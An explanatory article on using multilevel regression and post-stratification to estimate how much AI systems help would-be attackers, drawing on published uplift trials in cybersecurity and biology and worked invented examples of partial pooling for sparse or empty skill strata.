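# Multilevel regression and post-stratification for estimating AI misuse uplift from sparse trial data

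## Uplift trials and the attackers missing from them

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) is a statistical method for drawing conclusions about a population from an unrepresentative sample. Survey researchers developed it to estimate opinion in small groups, such as the voters of one US state, from national polls that include few people from each.

Developers and governments want to know how much an AI system would help someone who meant to build a weapon or break into a computer network. One way to find out is to run a trial with volunteers, but the volunteers are not attackers. A given trial has a few dozen plausible stand-ins for some kinds of attacker, three or four for others, and none for the rest.

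### What an uplift trial measures

Uplift is the change in people's success at a task caused by access to an AI system. To measure it, researchers recruit participants, give them a task that stands in for part of an attack, and randomly assign them to two groups, or arms. The treatment arm may use the AI system, while the control arm works without it, often with an ordinary internet connection. Random assignment tends to balance skill and persistence between the arms as the number of participants grows, so a gap in success rates too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the AI.

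A small trial can show a large difference between its arms by chance. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology to put a harmless gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce its protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with internet access and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 finished the procedure, compared with one of the five with internet access alone. If the AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either arm, random assignment would still have put three or more of them in the AI arm about 26% of the time. The researchers called the study a pilot without the power to give significant results.

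Uplift can be expressed on three scales. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, 10 succeed without AI and 20 succeed with it.

- The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it: 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points. ("Risk" is a word from medical statistics and means only the probability of the outcome.)
- The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second: 20% / 10% = 2.
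- The odds ratio compares odds, that is, successes divided by failures. The odds are 20/80 = 0.25 with AI and 10/90 = 0.11 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

Statisticians often work with the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)) for a success rate p. In the example, AI access raises the log-odds from −2.20 to −1.39, a difference of 0.81, which is the logarithm of 2.25.

Within one trial, the three scales describe the same result, but they give different predictions when someone applies that result to a different group of people. The table applies the uplift from the example, held constant on each scale in turn, to groups with different starting success rates.

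| Success rate without AI | With AI, same risk difference (+10 points) | With AI, same risk ratio (×2) | With AI, same odds ratio (2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 70% | 120% (impossible) | 77% |

For people who almost always fail unaided, the same trial result implies a success rate of 2% or of 11%, depending on the scale. Data from the original group cannot show which is right. A ratio published without its starting rate has a related weakness. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That is strong evidence of uplift, but the gain in percentage points depends on how accurate the internet-only group was.

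### The RAND trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure uplift in hacking among lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete operation against a target system. The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

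On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Aguirre and colleagues offer these figures only as limited evidence that novices gain more. Most of their uplift estimates for completing a chain were statistically insignificant, and so were the differences in speed.

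A rough calculation shows how imprecise the estimates from a trial of this size can be. RAND's summary does not break the 157 participants down by tier, so suppose they were split evenly, with about 39 people in each combination of tier and arm. Suppose also that success rates rose from 30% to 48% among novices and from 60% to 65% among technical participants. The 95% confidence interval for the novices' uplift would then run from about −3 to +39 points. The 13-point gap in uplift between the tiers would have an interval of about 30 points on either side. A trial that is nearly large enough to detect uplift among novices is therefore still far too small to show that uplift differs between the tiers, and a risk assessor needs that difference to reason about anyone outside them.

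The harder chains were even less informative because nearly everyone failed them, with or without AI, which left little to compare between the arms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which works through a task largely on its own. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The 18-point and 5-point estimates therefore apply to the chatbots of 2025 and the way people used them, and better statistical analysis of the same 157 people would not bring them up to date.

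### Why attackers cannot be recruited, and who stands in for them

A stratum, which survey researchers call a cell, is a group of people who are alike in the traits that seem to matter for uplift. The RAND trial's skill tiers are strata on one trait, but threat analysts use more. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Even with two levels each, six attributes make 64 strata. If RAND's 157 participants were spread evenly across them, each stratum would have two or three people, or roughly one per arm.

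They also would not spread evenly, and no trial can reach some strata. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Nobody can recruit the staff of such a programme for a controlled trial and assign half of them to work without the model.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 separate studies, seven of which dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. The interviewees described recruitment as a central limit on how far their results generalise. Researchers trying to model malicious or highly capable attackers use students, professionals or experts in the relevant field instead, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from those of real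 adversaries. Cost can also rule out suitable people who are willing to take part. One interviewee who studied legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Most of the studies used convenience samples, recruited through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach, and the median sample across all 16 was 110 people. The interviewees were mostly American and only one worked at an AI company, so the findings may apply less well to developers' own unpublished trials.

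The choice of stand-in can bias the result in either direction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many of the relevant attackers, and that people with security clearances may know far more about the subject. Familiarity with AI matters too. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for a complete beginner with generative AI, and possibly a good deal more for the same person after six months of learning to use it. A trial that recorded only education would put the beginner and the experienced user in the same stratum.

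Some researchers deal with this by narrowing the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning, set a floor and a ceiling for participants' education. For the biological tasks, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a field such as microbiology, and could be studying for a biology degree but could not have finished one. These limits are good practice in one respect, because readers know exactly whom the result describes, but they leave the strata for people with no relevant skill and for people with medium or high skill empty by design. The researchers also gave each participant a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a motive. A persona can steer the choices a participant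 makes on paper, but it hardly reproduces an attacker's months of preparation or willingness to run physical risks.

The attackers missing from trials matter more if uplift varies between groups, and opinions differ on whether it does and in which direction. In the RAND figures, uplift appears to shrink as skill grows. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests instead that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. It also suggests that state programmes may gain less in relative terms, but that a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms because they already have specialists and equipment. It concludes that evaluators should report uplift separately for each group of users. Trials so far have produced few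 such results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants by the research organisation Active Site, found no significant variation in uplift with prior biology experience.

### The survey method

Pollsters have faced a version of this problem for decades. A national poll of a thousand people may include five from a small state, and none from that state in a particular band of age and education. MRP first uses multilevel regression, which fits a single statistical model to all respondents at once and predicts the answer for every stratum from its traits. Because the strata share one model, the fewer respondents a stratum has, the more its estimate depends on the pattern in the others. Post-stratification then averages these estimates, weighting each stratum by its share of the real population rather than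 its share of the sample. *Introduction to MRP*, an online textbook chapter, gives the example of middle-aged white women with postgraduate education in California. The model would estimate this stratum's opinion, and census figures would determine how much that estimate counts towards the state or national result.

Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, combined multilevel regression with post-stratification. Post-stratification was already a standard way to correct a survey for people it had missed or who had declined to answer, but it failed when the categories were so fine that many held few respondents or none. A hierarchical (multilevel) model let Gelman and Little use many more categories than classical methods could, and they tried it on US pre-election polls, with categories defined by state and the usual demographic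 traits. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied the approach to polls from the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections and found that it predicted the actual state results better than the models political scientists more commonly used. They expected it to be used more for measuring state opinion on many kinds of issues than for forecasting elections.

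Statisticians have since extended the method from estimating opinions to estimating treatment effects. *Generalizing Couple-Randomized Trials Under Limited Overlap and Missing Partner Linkage* (2026) cites 2021 work by Kennedy and Gelman and by Gao and colleagues that uses MRP to generalize the effects measured in a trial to a wider population. As of October 2026, no published trial of misuse uplift appears to have applied the full method. That use is still a proposal, and it lacks the population shares that pollsters get from a census, because there is no census of attackers.

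### An invented trial

A small example with invented numbers makes the mechanics easier to follow than the real trials do, since their published results rarely give success counts for every stratum. In the example below, 120 participants are sorted into strata by skill and split evenly between the arms, and each either completes or fails one task.

| Stratum | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
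|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | +20 points | 2.0 | 2.67 |
| Some training | 6 of 16 (38%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | +19 points | 1.5 | 2.14 |
| Professionals | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | −25 points | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Specialists | no participants | no participants | – | – | – |
| All participants | 17 of 60 (28%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | +17 points | 1.6 | 2.07 |

The bottom row, which a headline would report, mostly reflects novices, who make up two thirds of the sample. Their uplift is the most precisely measured in the table, but its 95% interval still runs from about 0 to 40 points. For people with some training, the interval runs from roughly −15 to +53 points.

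The row for professionals is based on only eight people, so its negative risk difference is weak evidence that AI access harms them. One more success in the AI arm would have brought the risk difference to zero, and two more would have brought it to +25 points. If the AI made no difference to any of the eight, random assignment alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable to the AI half the time. The row is still worth keeping because professionals seem to do well without help, which leaves less room for uplift in percentage points.

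Specialists are the hardest group to estimate, and often the one the risk assessor most wants to know about. The trial has no data on them, so any estimate of their uplift has to come from the other three rows and an assumption about how the pattern continues beyond the last of them. Following the first two rows suggests an uplift of about 20 points, while taking the professionals' result at face value suggests a negative number.

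## Modelling success and uplift in each stratum

The multilevel regression in MRP replaces guesses like these with a formula that predicts the success rate of every stratum in each arm, including strata with no participants. When each participant attempts one task, the formula is:

log-odds of success = common baseline + stratum baseline + (common uplift + stratum uplift) × AI access

AI access is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, so the terms in brackets apply only to people who had the AI. The formula uses log-odds because any number on that scale converts to a success rate between 0% and 100%. A model that added percentage points directly could predict a rate above 100%.

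### The formula, one term at a time

The table below shows the formula fitted to the invented trial of 120 people, with one term added per row. Entries with two figures give the predicted success rate without AI, then with AI.

| Terms in the formula | Novices | Some training | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common baseline | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| + stratum baseline | 30% | 47% | 63% |
| + common uplift | 22% → 38% | 37% → 56% | 54% → 71% |
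| + stratum uplift | 20% → 40% | 38% → 56% | 75% → 50% |

The common baseline alone gives everyone the same chance of success, 44 in 120. Stratum baselines account for differences in skill but not for who had the AI. The common uplift adds one number to the log-odds of everyone in the AI arm, which multiplies their odds by the same ratio, here 2.14. With this term, the model predicts that AI raises professionals' success from 54% to 71%, although the professionals in the trial did worse with AI. Like the trial's headline figure, the common odds ratio mainly reflects novices. With the stratum uplift, each stratum has its own odds ratio, and the predictions match the raw results exactly.

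These figures come from an ordinary regression, which puts no limit on the stratum terms. In a multilevel regression, the stratum baselines come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the stratum uplifts come from another. The data determine the width of each distribution. The standard deviation of the stratum uplifts, written τ and called the between-stratum spread, measures how much true uplift differs between strata, in log-odds. If τ is zero, all strata share one odds ratio, as in the third row. If τ is very large, the estimates approach the raw results in the fourth row. For values in between, each stratum's estimate falls between those two rows, and it is closer to the shared odds ratio when the stratum has fewer participants.

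### Why uplift has to vary between strata

A simpler model would use one odds ratio for everyone. Uplift in percentage points would still vary with the baseline, as the table shows for odds ratios of 2 and 4.16.

| Success rate without AI | With AI, odds ratio 2 | With AI, odds ratio 4.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% (+4.5 points) | 18.0% (+13.0 points) |
| 50% | 66.7% (+16.7 points) | 80.6% (+30.6 points) |
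| 90% | 94.7% (+4.7 points) | 97.4% (+7.4 points) |

The larger figure, from the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, is an odds ratio, although the paper describes it as a multiple of accuracy. Novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly three and a half.

Suppose that the odds ratio is 2 in every stratum, and that without AI 80% of the target population succeeds 5% of the time and the other 20% succeeds half the time. Post-stratification then gives an average uplift of 7 percentage points. Reversing the shares doubles this to 14 points, but only because more people start near 50%, where a given odds ratio changes the success rate most. An odds ratio recalculated from the averaged success rates would be 1.63 for the first population and 1.78 for the second. These are below 2 because of how odds average, and they don't mean that the AI helps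 anyone less. A model with a single odds ratio assumes that the AI helps every kind of attacker equally on the log-odds scale, so reweighting its results cannot show whether it helps some more than others.

Gao, Kennedy and Simpson (2022), in *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, state that an unrepresentative sample does not bias the estimated treatment effect if the treatment works equally well for everyone, but does if effects differ and the analysis does not adjust for the difference. Their model gives each group one coefficient for its outcome without treatment and another for the treatment's effect. They modelled the outcome, school grades, directly rather than converting it to log-odds.

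The RAND trial shows why the model needs both kinds of coefficient. On the easiest attack chain, Aguirre and colleagues found uplifts of 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but RAND's summary does not give the success rates behind them. With the rates assumed earlier (30% to 48% for novices and 60% to 65% for technical participants), the odds ratios would be 2.15 and 1.24, so uplift would shrink with skill on the odds scale too. If technical participants instead went from 90% to 95%, their odds ratio would be 2.11, almost the same as the novices', and the 13-point gap would exist only because technical participants had little room to improve.

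### Trials with several tasks

Many trials give each participant more than one task. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gave 153 people five tasks each, for 765 outcomes. Someone careful and patient will probably do well on several tasks, so these outcomes contain less information than outcomes from 765 separate people would. A participant effect, which raises or lowers one person's log-odds on every task, accounts for this. Without it, the model would treat each person's results as if they came from different people, and its intervals would be too narrow.

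Tasks need a baseline and an uplift of their own, because AI may help much more with some than with others. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, average scores with AI were 23 points higher than without it on a virology test, 31 points higher on a test about human pathogens, and 61 points higher on a coding exercise. The full formula becomes:

log-odds of success = common baseline + stratum baseline + task baseline + participant effect + (common uplift + stratum uplift + task uplift) × AI access

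The analysis of the laboratory trial included participant effects and an uplift for each task, but no uplift for each kind of person, so it covers only part of this formula.

The formula has no uplift term for individuals because, when each person works in only one arm, we can't observe how they would have done in the other. A crossover design, in which people work first without AI and then with it, removes differences between people by comparing each person's two results. Gupta and colleagues asked one group to write an attack plan without AI and revise it with AI on a second day. But nobody in the study spent a second day revising a plan without AI, so the comparison mixes the AI's help with the benefit of another day's work.

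### Predicting an empty stratum from a skill score

If a stratum has no participants, the formula can still give it the common baseline and the common uplift, with a wide margin for the unmeasured stratum terms. Gao and colleagues used this approach in a simulated trial that included about 70 of more than 11,000 schools. They predicted results for the other schools by drawing from the distribution of effects estimated from those 70. In the invented trial, this approach would treat specialists as typical members of a population made up of novices, people with some training and professionals, even though an assessor knows that specialists are more skilled.

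A stratum-level predictor brings this knowledge in. It is a trait of the stratum itself, such as a skill score, which an analyst can assign even if nobody from the stratum took part. The stratum uplift then has two parts:

stratum uplift = slope × skill score + leftover

The leftover is whatever the score does not explain, and τ now measures the spread of the leftovers. The stratum baseline has its own slope and leftover. Simpler models have a common fault, which is that they can pull estimates for small groups too far towards the overall average. The survey version of this model in Si (2022), *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, addresses this. Si's condition for using it is that the predictors should explain enough that the remaining differences between groups look like the result of random assignment. Pollsters can partly check this against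 the groups they reached, but an empty stratum has no data to check it against.

Suppose the strata in the invented trial are coded 0 for novices, 1 for people with some training, 2 for professionals and 3 for specialists. A logistic regression in which baseline and uplift both follow a straight line across these codes, with no deviations for individual strata, predicts that AI reduces specialists' success rate from 86% to 70%, an odds ratio of 0.38. The 95% interval for that odds ratio runs from about 0.01 to 10, so the data are compatible with AI greatly hindering or greatly helping specialists. Without the eight professionals, a line through the other two strata predicts that specialists' success rate rises from 78% to 83%. Extrapolating from the same two strata in percentage points instead of log-odds gave an uplift of about 20 points.

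Even the very wide interval is too narrow, because the model assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that specialists are exactly as far above professionals as professionals are above people with some training. If specialists scored 4 instead of 3, the predicted odds ratio would fall from 0.38 to 0.19. The trial contains no evidence on which score is right.

Real trials face the same difficulty. The laboratory trial tested whether uplift on one task, growing human cells, depended on experience in biology. The odds ratio for uplift was multiplied by 0.68 for each additional standard deviation of experience (95% interval 0.34 to 1.36), so uplift may fall steeply with experience or rise moderately. The participants averaged about 5 on a 30-point scale of experience, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a biologist who scored 25 would be more than four standard deviations above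 the average participant. Extrapolated to that biologist, the interval implies an odds ratio between about 0.01 and about 4 times that of the average participant.

### How finely to divide people into strata

An analyst could define a few broad strata or many narrow ones. Broad strata contain more participants, but the people in them differ more. A stratum of "skilled" people might include both a recent graduate and someone who has spent ten years breaking into networks. If the trial recruited only recent graduates, the estimate for that stratum would describe only them. Narrow strata make it more reasonable to assume that an attacker would perform like the participants in the same stratum, but most of them will have few or no participants.

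Multilevel regression makes narrow strata more practical because traits can contribute separately. Six two-level traits make 64 strata, and estimating each stratum on its own would require 128 success rates, one for each arm in each stratum. If each trait instead adds a fixed amount to the baseline and a fixed amount to the uplift, the model needs only 14 main coefficients: a common baseline, a common uplift and two for each trait. A leftover term for each stratum can absorb some departures from this pattern, but the main coefficients assume that trait effects add together. If money matters only to attackers who already have skill, the model will overestimate the effect of money for novices and underestimate it for experts, unless the analyst adds a term for the combination or the trial has enough people in those strata to correct the estimate.

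Choosing the traits matters more than choosing the number of levels. Traits used to link a sample to its population are called auxiliary variables, and Si writes that the success of MRP depends heavily on having ones that are strongly related to the outcome. Citing earlier work by the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little, Si adds that the model should account for everything that affects who ends up in the sample. For an uplift trial, that includes motive, persistence and tolerance of risk. To account for selection, Si proposes estimating each person's probability of being in the sample and using it as a further predictor. This requires information about people outside the sample, which does not exist for attackers.

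A trait can be worth including in the model even if it does not change uplift in log-odds. In the laboratory trial, each standard deviation of non-verbal reasoning ability roughly doubled the odds of success at growing cells (odds ratio 1.91, 95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). The trial found no sign that reasoning ability changed the odds ratio for AI access, although the interval was wide. A stratum with stronger reasoning would still have a different uplift in percentage points because its baseline success rate is different. These results call for caution because only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, which came at the end of the trial.

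Traits that AI access can change should not define strata. The trial also recorded how much text each person exchanged with the AI models, but that amount depended partly on how well their work was going. Strata based on it would not be comparable between the arms, which would undo the benefit of random assignment.

### Traits recorded in the trial but unknown for attackers

Post-stratification needs a population frame, a table of the strata and their shares of the target population. A trial may record useful traits that the frame lacks. For example, researchers can ask participants how familiar they are with AI, but a threat analyst who can roughly estimate how many attackers are skilled may have no idea how many of them use AI well.

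Gao and colleagues had this problem with students' previous grades, which they knew for the students in the trial but not for the wider population. They fitted a second multilevel model to predict previous grades from traits that the frame did contain, such as school, gender and the mother's education. They then drew 1,000 plausible previous grades for each stratum, predicted the outcome for each grade, and averaged the predictions. They called the method MRP with multiple imputation, where imputation means filling in missing values. Drawing many values keeps the uncertainty about previous grades in the final result, which a single best guess for each stratum would leave out.

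In an uplift trial, the second model would predict familiarity with AI from skill and the other traits in the frame. This works only if attackers are as familiar with AI as volunteers of the same skill. The assumption was reasonable in Gao and colleagues' simulation, where the trial sample closely resembled the population. It is much weaker for attackers, who could spend months learning to use AI for a particular purpose. A more transparent option is to estimate uplift twice, first assuming that attackers are beginners with AI and then that they are experienced. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the missing trait matters.

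### The link between baseline and uplift

People who do well without AI may gain less from it, or more if expertise helps them use it. The model can include this link as a correlation between baseline and uplift across strata, as Gao and colleagues' model does. The correlation matters most for strata with little data in the AI arm, because it lets the model use their baselines to help estimate their uplifts.

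Suppose stratum baselines and uplifts have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and the correlation between them is −0.6. For a stratum whose baseline is 1.5 above average, the expected uplift is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.45 below the common uplift. If the common uplift is 0.8 (an odds ratio of 2.23), the expected uplift for this stratum is 0.35 (an odds ratio of 1.42).

Raw results tend to exaggerate a negative correlation between baseline and uplift. If a stratum's control arm happens to do unusually well, its baseline looks too high and its uplift too low. This may have happened with the professionals in the invented trial, who had only four people in each arm. Plotting raw uplift against raw baseline would show a negative correlation even if the true correlation were zero. Fitting baselines and uplifts together allows the model to account for chance in the control arm, but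 three or four strata provide little information about the correlation, so the result depends largely on what the analyst assumed about it beforehand.

### Using partial progress when few people finish

When almost nobody completes a task, scoring how far people got can recover some of the lost information. A cumulative logit model, also called a proportional-odds model, estimates the probability of reaching at least a given step instead of the probability of success. Each step has its own baseline, and a single uplift applies to all of them. For example, if 60%, 20% and 4% of people reach three successive steps without AI, and AI doubles the odds of reaching each step, then 75%, 33% and 8% reach them with AI. Stratum terms enter the formula as before.

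For each of four tasks, the laboratory trial's researchers fitted a model of this kind to the furthest step each participant reached. The scale for growing cells had six levels, from never thawing the cells to keeping them alive through three rounds of transfer to fresh containers. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps across the four tasks. The probability that AI improved progress, given the data and the model, was between 81% and 96% depending on the task. These results are more informative than the completion rates, but they describe progress, and a risk assessor usually cares about completion.

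Uplift on individual steps can differ from uplift in completing the task. In the DNA assembly task, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last, which was the only exception among the 22 steps. In the RAND trial, novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions in each attack chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpreted as help with getting started. If a model has one uplift for all steps, its estimate would depend mostly on the early steps, where outcomes vary most, and could overstate uplift in completing the task. Allowing a different uplift at each step avoids this, but the estimate for the last step then depends on the few people who finished.

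Gupta and colleagues had specialists rate the accuracy and completeness of each part of a written attack plan on an 11-point scale. A cumulative model can handle such ratings, but it needs a term for each rater because some experts mark more harshly than others. The uplift it estimates is an improvement in expert ratings, and converting that into a probability that someone could carry out the plan requires evidence from outside the trial.

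## How partial pooling gives thin and empty strata an estimate

When the between-stratum spread τ is infinite, each stratum's estimate uses only its own participants' results, which is called no pooling. When τ is zero, all strata get the same estimate, which is called complete pooling. Any value in between gives partial pooling, where each stratum's estimate is a weighted average of its own result and the average across strata.

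In the invented trial of 120 people, specialists get no estimate without pooling, and complete pooling gives them one only by assuming that their odds ratio is the same as everyone else's.

### The weight on a stratum's own data

Let y be a stratum's raw log odds ratio and s its standard error, which is the typical distance between y and the stratum's true uplift because of chance. Let μ be the average true uplift across strata, or common mean. Partial pooling estimates the stratum's uplift as

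estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × μ

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Both y and μ are imperfect guides. The raw result y misses the true uplift because the stratum has few participants, and the variance of that error is s². The common mean misses it because strata really do differ, and the variance of that error is τ². If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the estimate is

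w² × s² + (1 − w)² × τ²

This is smallest when w × s² = (1 − w) × τ², which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The fewer participants a stratum has, the larger its s and the smaller the weight on its own result.

*Hierarchical Gaussian Models*, a set of lecture notes, derives the same weight by Bayesian reasoning, with the normal distribution of true effects as the prior and the group's own result as the data. The formula is also standard in meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) gives the remaining share, s²/(s² + τ²), which goes to the average across studies.

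The common mean μ must also be estimated from the data. A stratum's raw result differs from μ both by chance and because the stratum's true uplift differs from μ, so its total variance around μ is s² + τ². The best estimate of μ weights each stratum by 1/(s² + τ²).

### The invented trial with τ set to 0.5

Suppose that τ is 0.5. About two thirds of strata would then have a true odds ratio within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. The raw log odds ratios in the trial are 0.98 for novices, 0.76 for people with some training and −1.10 for professionals, with standard errors of 0.51, 0.72 and 1.53. The weights for the common mean are therefore 1.96, 1.30 and 0.39, and the mean is

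(1.96 × 0.98 + 1.30 × 0.76 − 0.39 × 1.10) / (1.96 + 1.30 + 0.39) = 0.68

The table shows the results of each approach. The standard deviations in the last column measure the remaining uncertainty about each stratum's uplift, including uncertainty about the common mean.

| Stratum | No pooling (standard error) | Complete pooling | Weight on own data | Partial pooling (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
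| Novices | 0.98 (0.51) | 0.77 | 49% | 0.83 (0.45) |
| Some training | 0.76 (0.72) | 0.77 | 32% | 0.71 (0.54) |
| Professionals | −1.10 (1.53) | 0.77 | 10% | 0.51 (0.67) |
| Specialists | none | 0.77 | 0% | 0.68 (0.72) |

Partial pooling raises the estimated odds ratio for the eight professionals, who seemed to be hindered by AI, from 0.33 to 1.67, which is a positive uplift. Their own result gets only about 10% of the weight, and the rest goes to a common mean that mostly reflects the other two strata. Their poor result also lowers that mean from 0.89 to 0.68 on the log-odds scale, which lowers the estimates for the other strata.

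This is a reasonable estimate if professionals resemble the other strata, because their raw result was weak evidence. But if AI does get in professionals' way, the estimate is a bad one, because a trial with four of them in each arm could hardly detect the effect. Suppose that 75% of professionals succeed without AI and 50% with it, as in the sample. The partially pooled estimate would still be slightly positive (0.06) with 12 professionals in each arm, and slightly negative (−0.08) with 16. Their own result would get half the weight only with about 37 in each arm.

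The calculation is approximate because it treats each raw log odds ratio as normally distributed with a known standard error, which is crude for a stratum of eight people. A full multilevel regression models the counts of successes and failures directly. A tutorial from Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, fits all three approaches to such counts. One version of its partial pooling uses a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, as this calculation does.

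### Rubin's eight schools

The classic example of partial pooling is *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (Rubin, 1981), which analysed coaching programmes for the SAT, a US college admission test, in eight high schools. Each school ran its own randomized experiment. The estimated gains were 28, 8, −3, 7, −1, 1, 18 and 12 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18 points. Rubin aimed partly to improve the estimate for each school, including the one with the largest observed effect.

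That school, school A, had an estimated gain of 28 points with a standard error of 15. Phil Price (2014) describes two obvious ways to estimate its true gain. Accepting the 28 points gives an unbiased estimate but ignores considerable evidence that similar courses usually gain less than 20 points. Using the average across schools, 8 points, is plausible because the schools differ no more than chance would produce, but it assumes that different teachers with different students had exactly the same effect. Rubin's model puts school A's gain at about 10 points, with a 50% chance that it is between 7 and 16. *Hierarchical Gaussian Models* repeats the analysis with slightly different assumptions about τ and estimates 8.7. Its estimates for all eight schools fall between 5 and 9 points, although the raw results ranged from −3 to 28.

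Price used the same model to estimate indoor levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in the counties of Minnesota. The highest average in the survey, 500 becquerels per cubic metre, came from a county with only two measured homes. Among counties with more than 100 measurements, the averages ranged from 83 to 136. Small samples produce the most extreme averages, so the two homes probably had unusually high levels for their county. With partial pooling and a few explanatory variables, his estimate for the county fell to 192. A commenter objected that such an estimate looks reasonable only because the analyst's expectations went into it. Andrew Gelman, Price's co-author, answered that they had checked the model by predicting data they had held back. The commenter replied that the check used counties with at least 50 measurements, which may differ from counties with few.

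Partial pooling does not always predict best. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) tested no pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling on Rubin's data by leaving out one school at a time and predicting its result from the other seven. Complete pooling did slightly better than partial pooling, scoring 60.8 against 62.8 (lower is better). No pooling could not be scored, because separate estimates for seven schools give no prediction for an eighth. Separate estimates for the other strata in an uplift trial likewise give no prediction for an empty one.

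The paper nevertheless prefers partial pooling, because nobody believes τ is exactly zero. Complete pooling would put the chance that school C's programme worked better than school A's at 50%, even though A's observed gain was 28 points and C's was −3. The advantage of partial pooling can be clearer with more data. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) held back about 20% of its records and found that partial pooling predicted them better than either extreme. But those records came from the same dataset as the rest. Neither test shows how well the method predicts a group that differs systematically from every group in the data, which is the problem attackers pose.

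### An estimate for a stratum with no participants

Specialists have no result of their own, so the model assigns them the common mean, 0.68, which is an odds ratio of about 2. The estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The common mean is itself an estimate, with a standard error of 0.52. And even if it were known exactly, specialists' true uplift would differ from it by a typical amount of τ, or 0.5. The two variances add:

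standard deviation = √(0.52² + 0.5²) = 0.72

The resulting 95% interval for specialists' odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 8. The model gives a probability of about 83% that AI helps them.

It is easy to leave out the second source of uncertainty, because most analyses report the standard error of the mean. To illustrate the danger, Higgins and colleagues compare eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, where results hardly vary beyond chance, with 80 invented studies where results vary widely. The two sets have the same average effect and standard error, but only the first set's average is much use to a doctor predicting the effect in the next hospital. Higgins and colleagues consider the predicted effect in a new study potentially the most relevant result of a meta-analysis.

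Recruiting more people from the same three strata would not remove this uncertainty. With thousands of novices, people with some training and professionals, the trial would measure the uplift in each of those strata almost exactly. The standard deviation for specialists would still be at least 0.5, plus some uncertainty about the mean of the distribution, which the trial would have sampled only three times. Recruiting more kinds of people would reduce the uncertainty about the mean, but the 0.5 would shrink only if the trial recruited specialists.

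The figure of 0.72 also assumes that τ is known, and three strata provide very little information about it. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the usual correction for an estimated τ, which multiplies the standard deviation by a number larger than 1.96 when there are few studies. For three studies, the multiplier is 12.7. If the τ of 0.5 were estimated from the three strata, the interval for specialists would extend 9.2 either side of 0.68 on the log-odds scale, which would rule out almost nothing. The narrower interval therefore depends on a value of τ from outside this trial, and a larger value would widen it.

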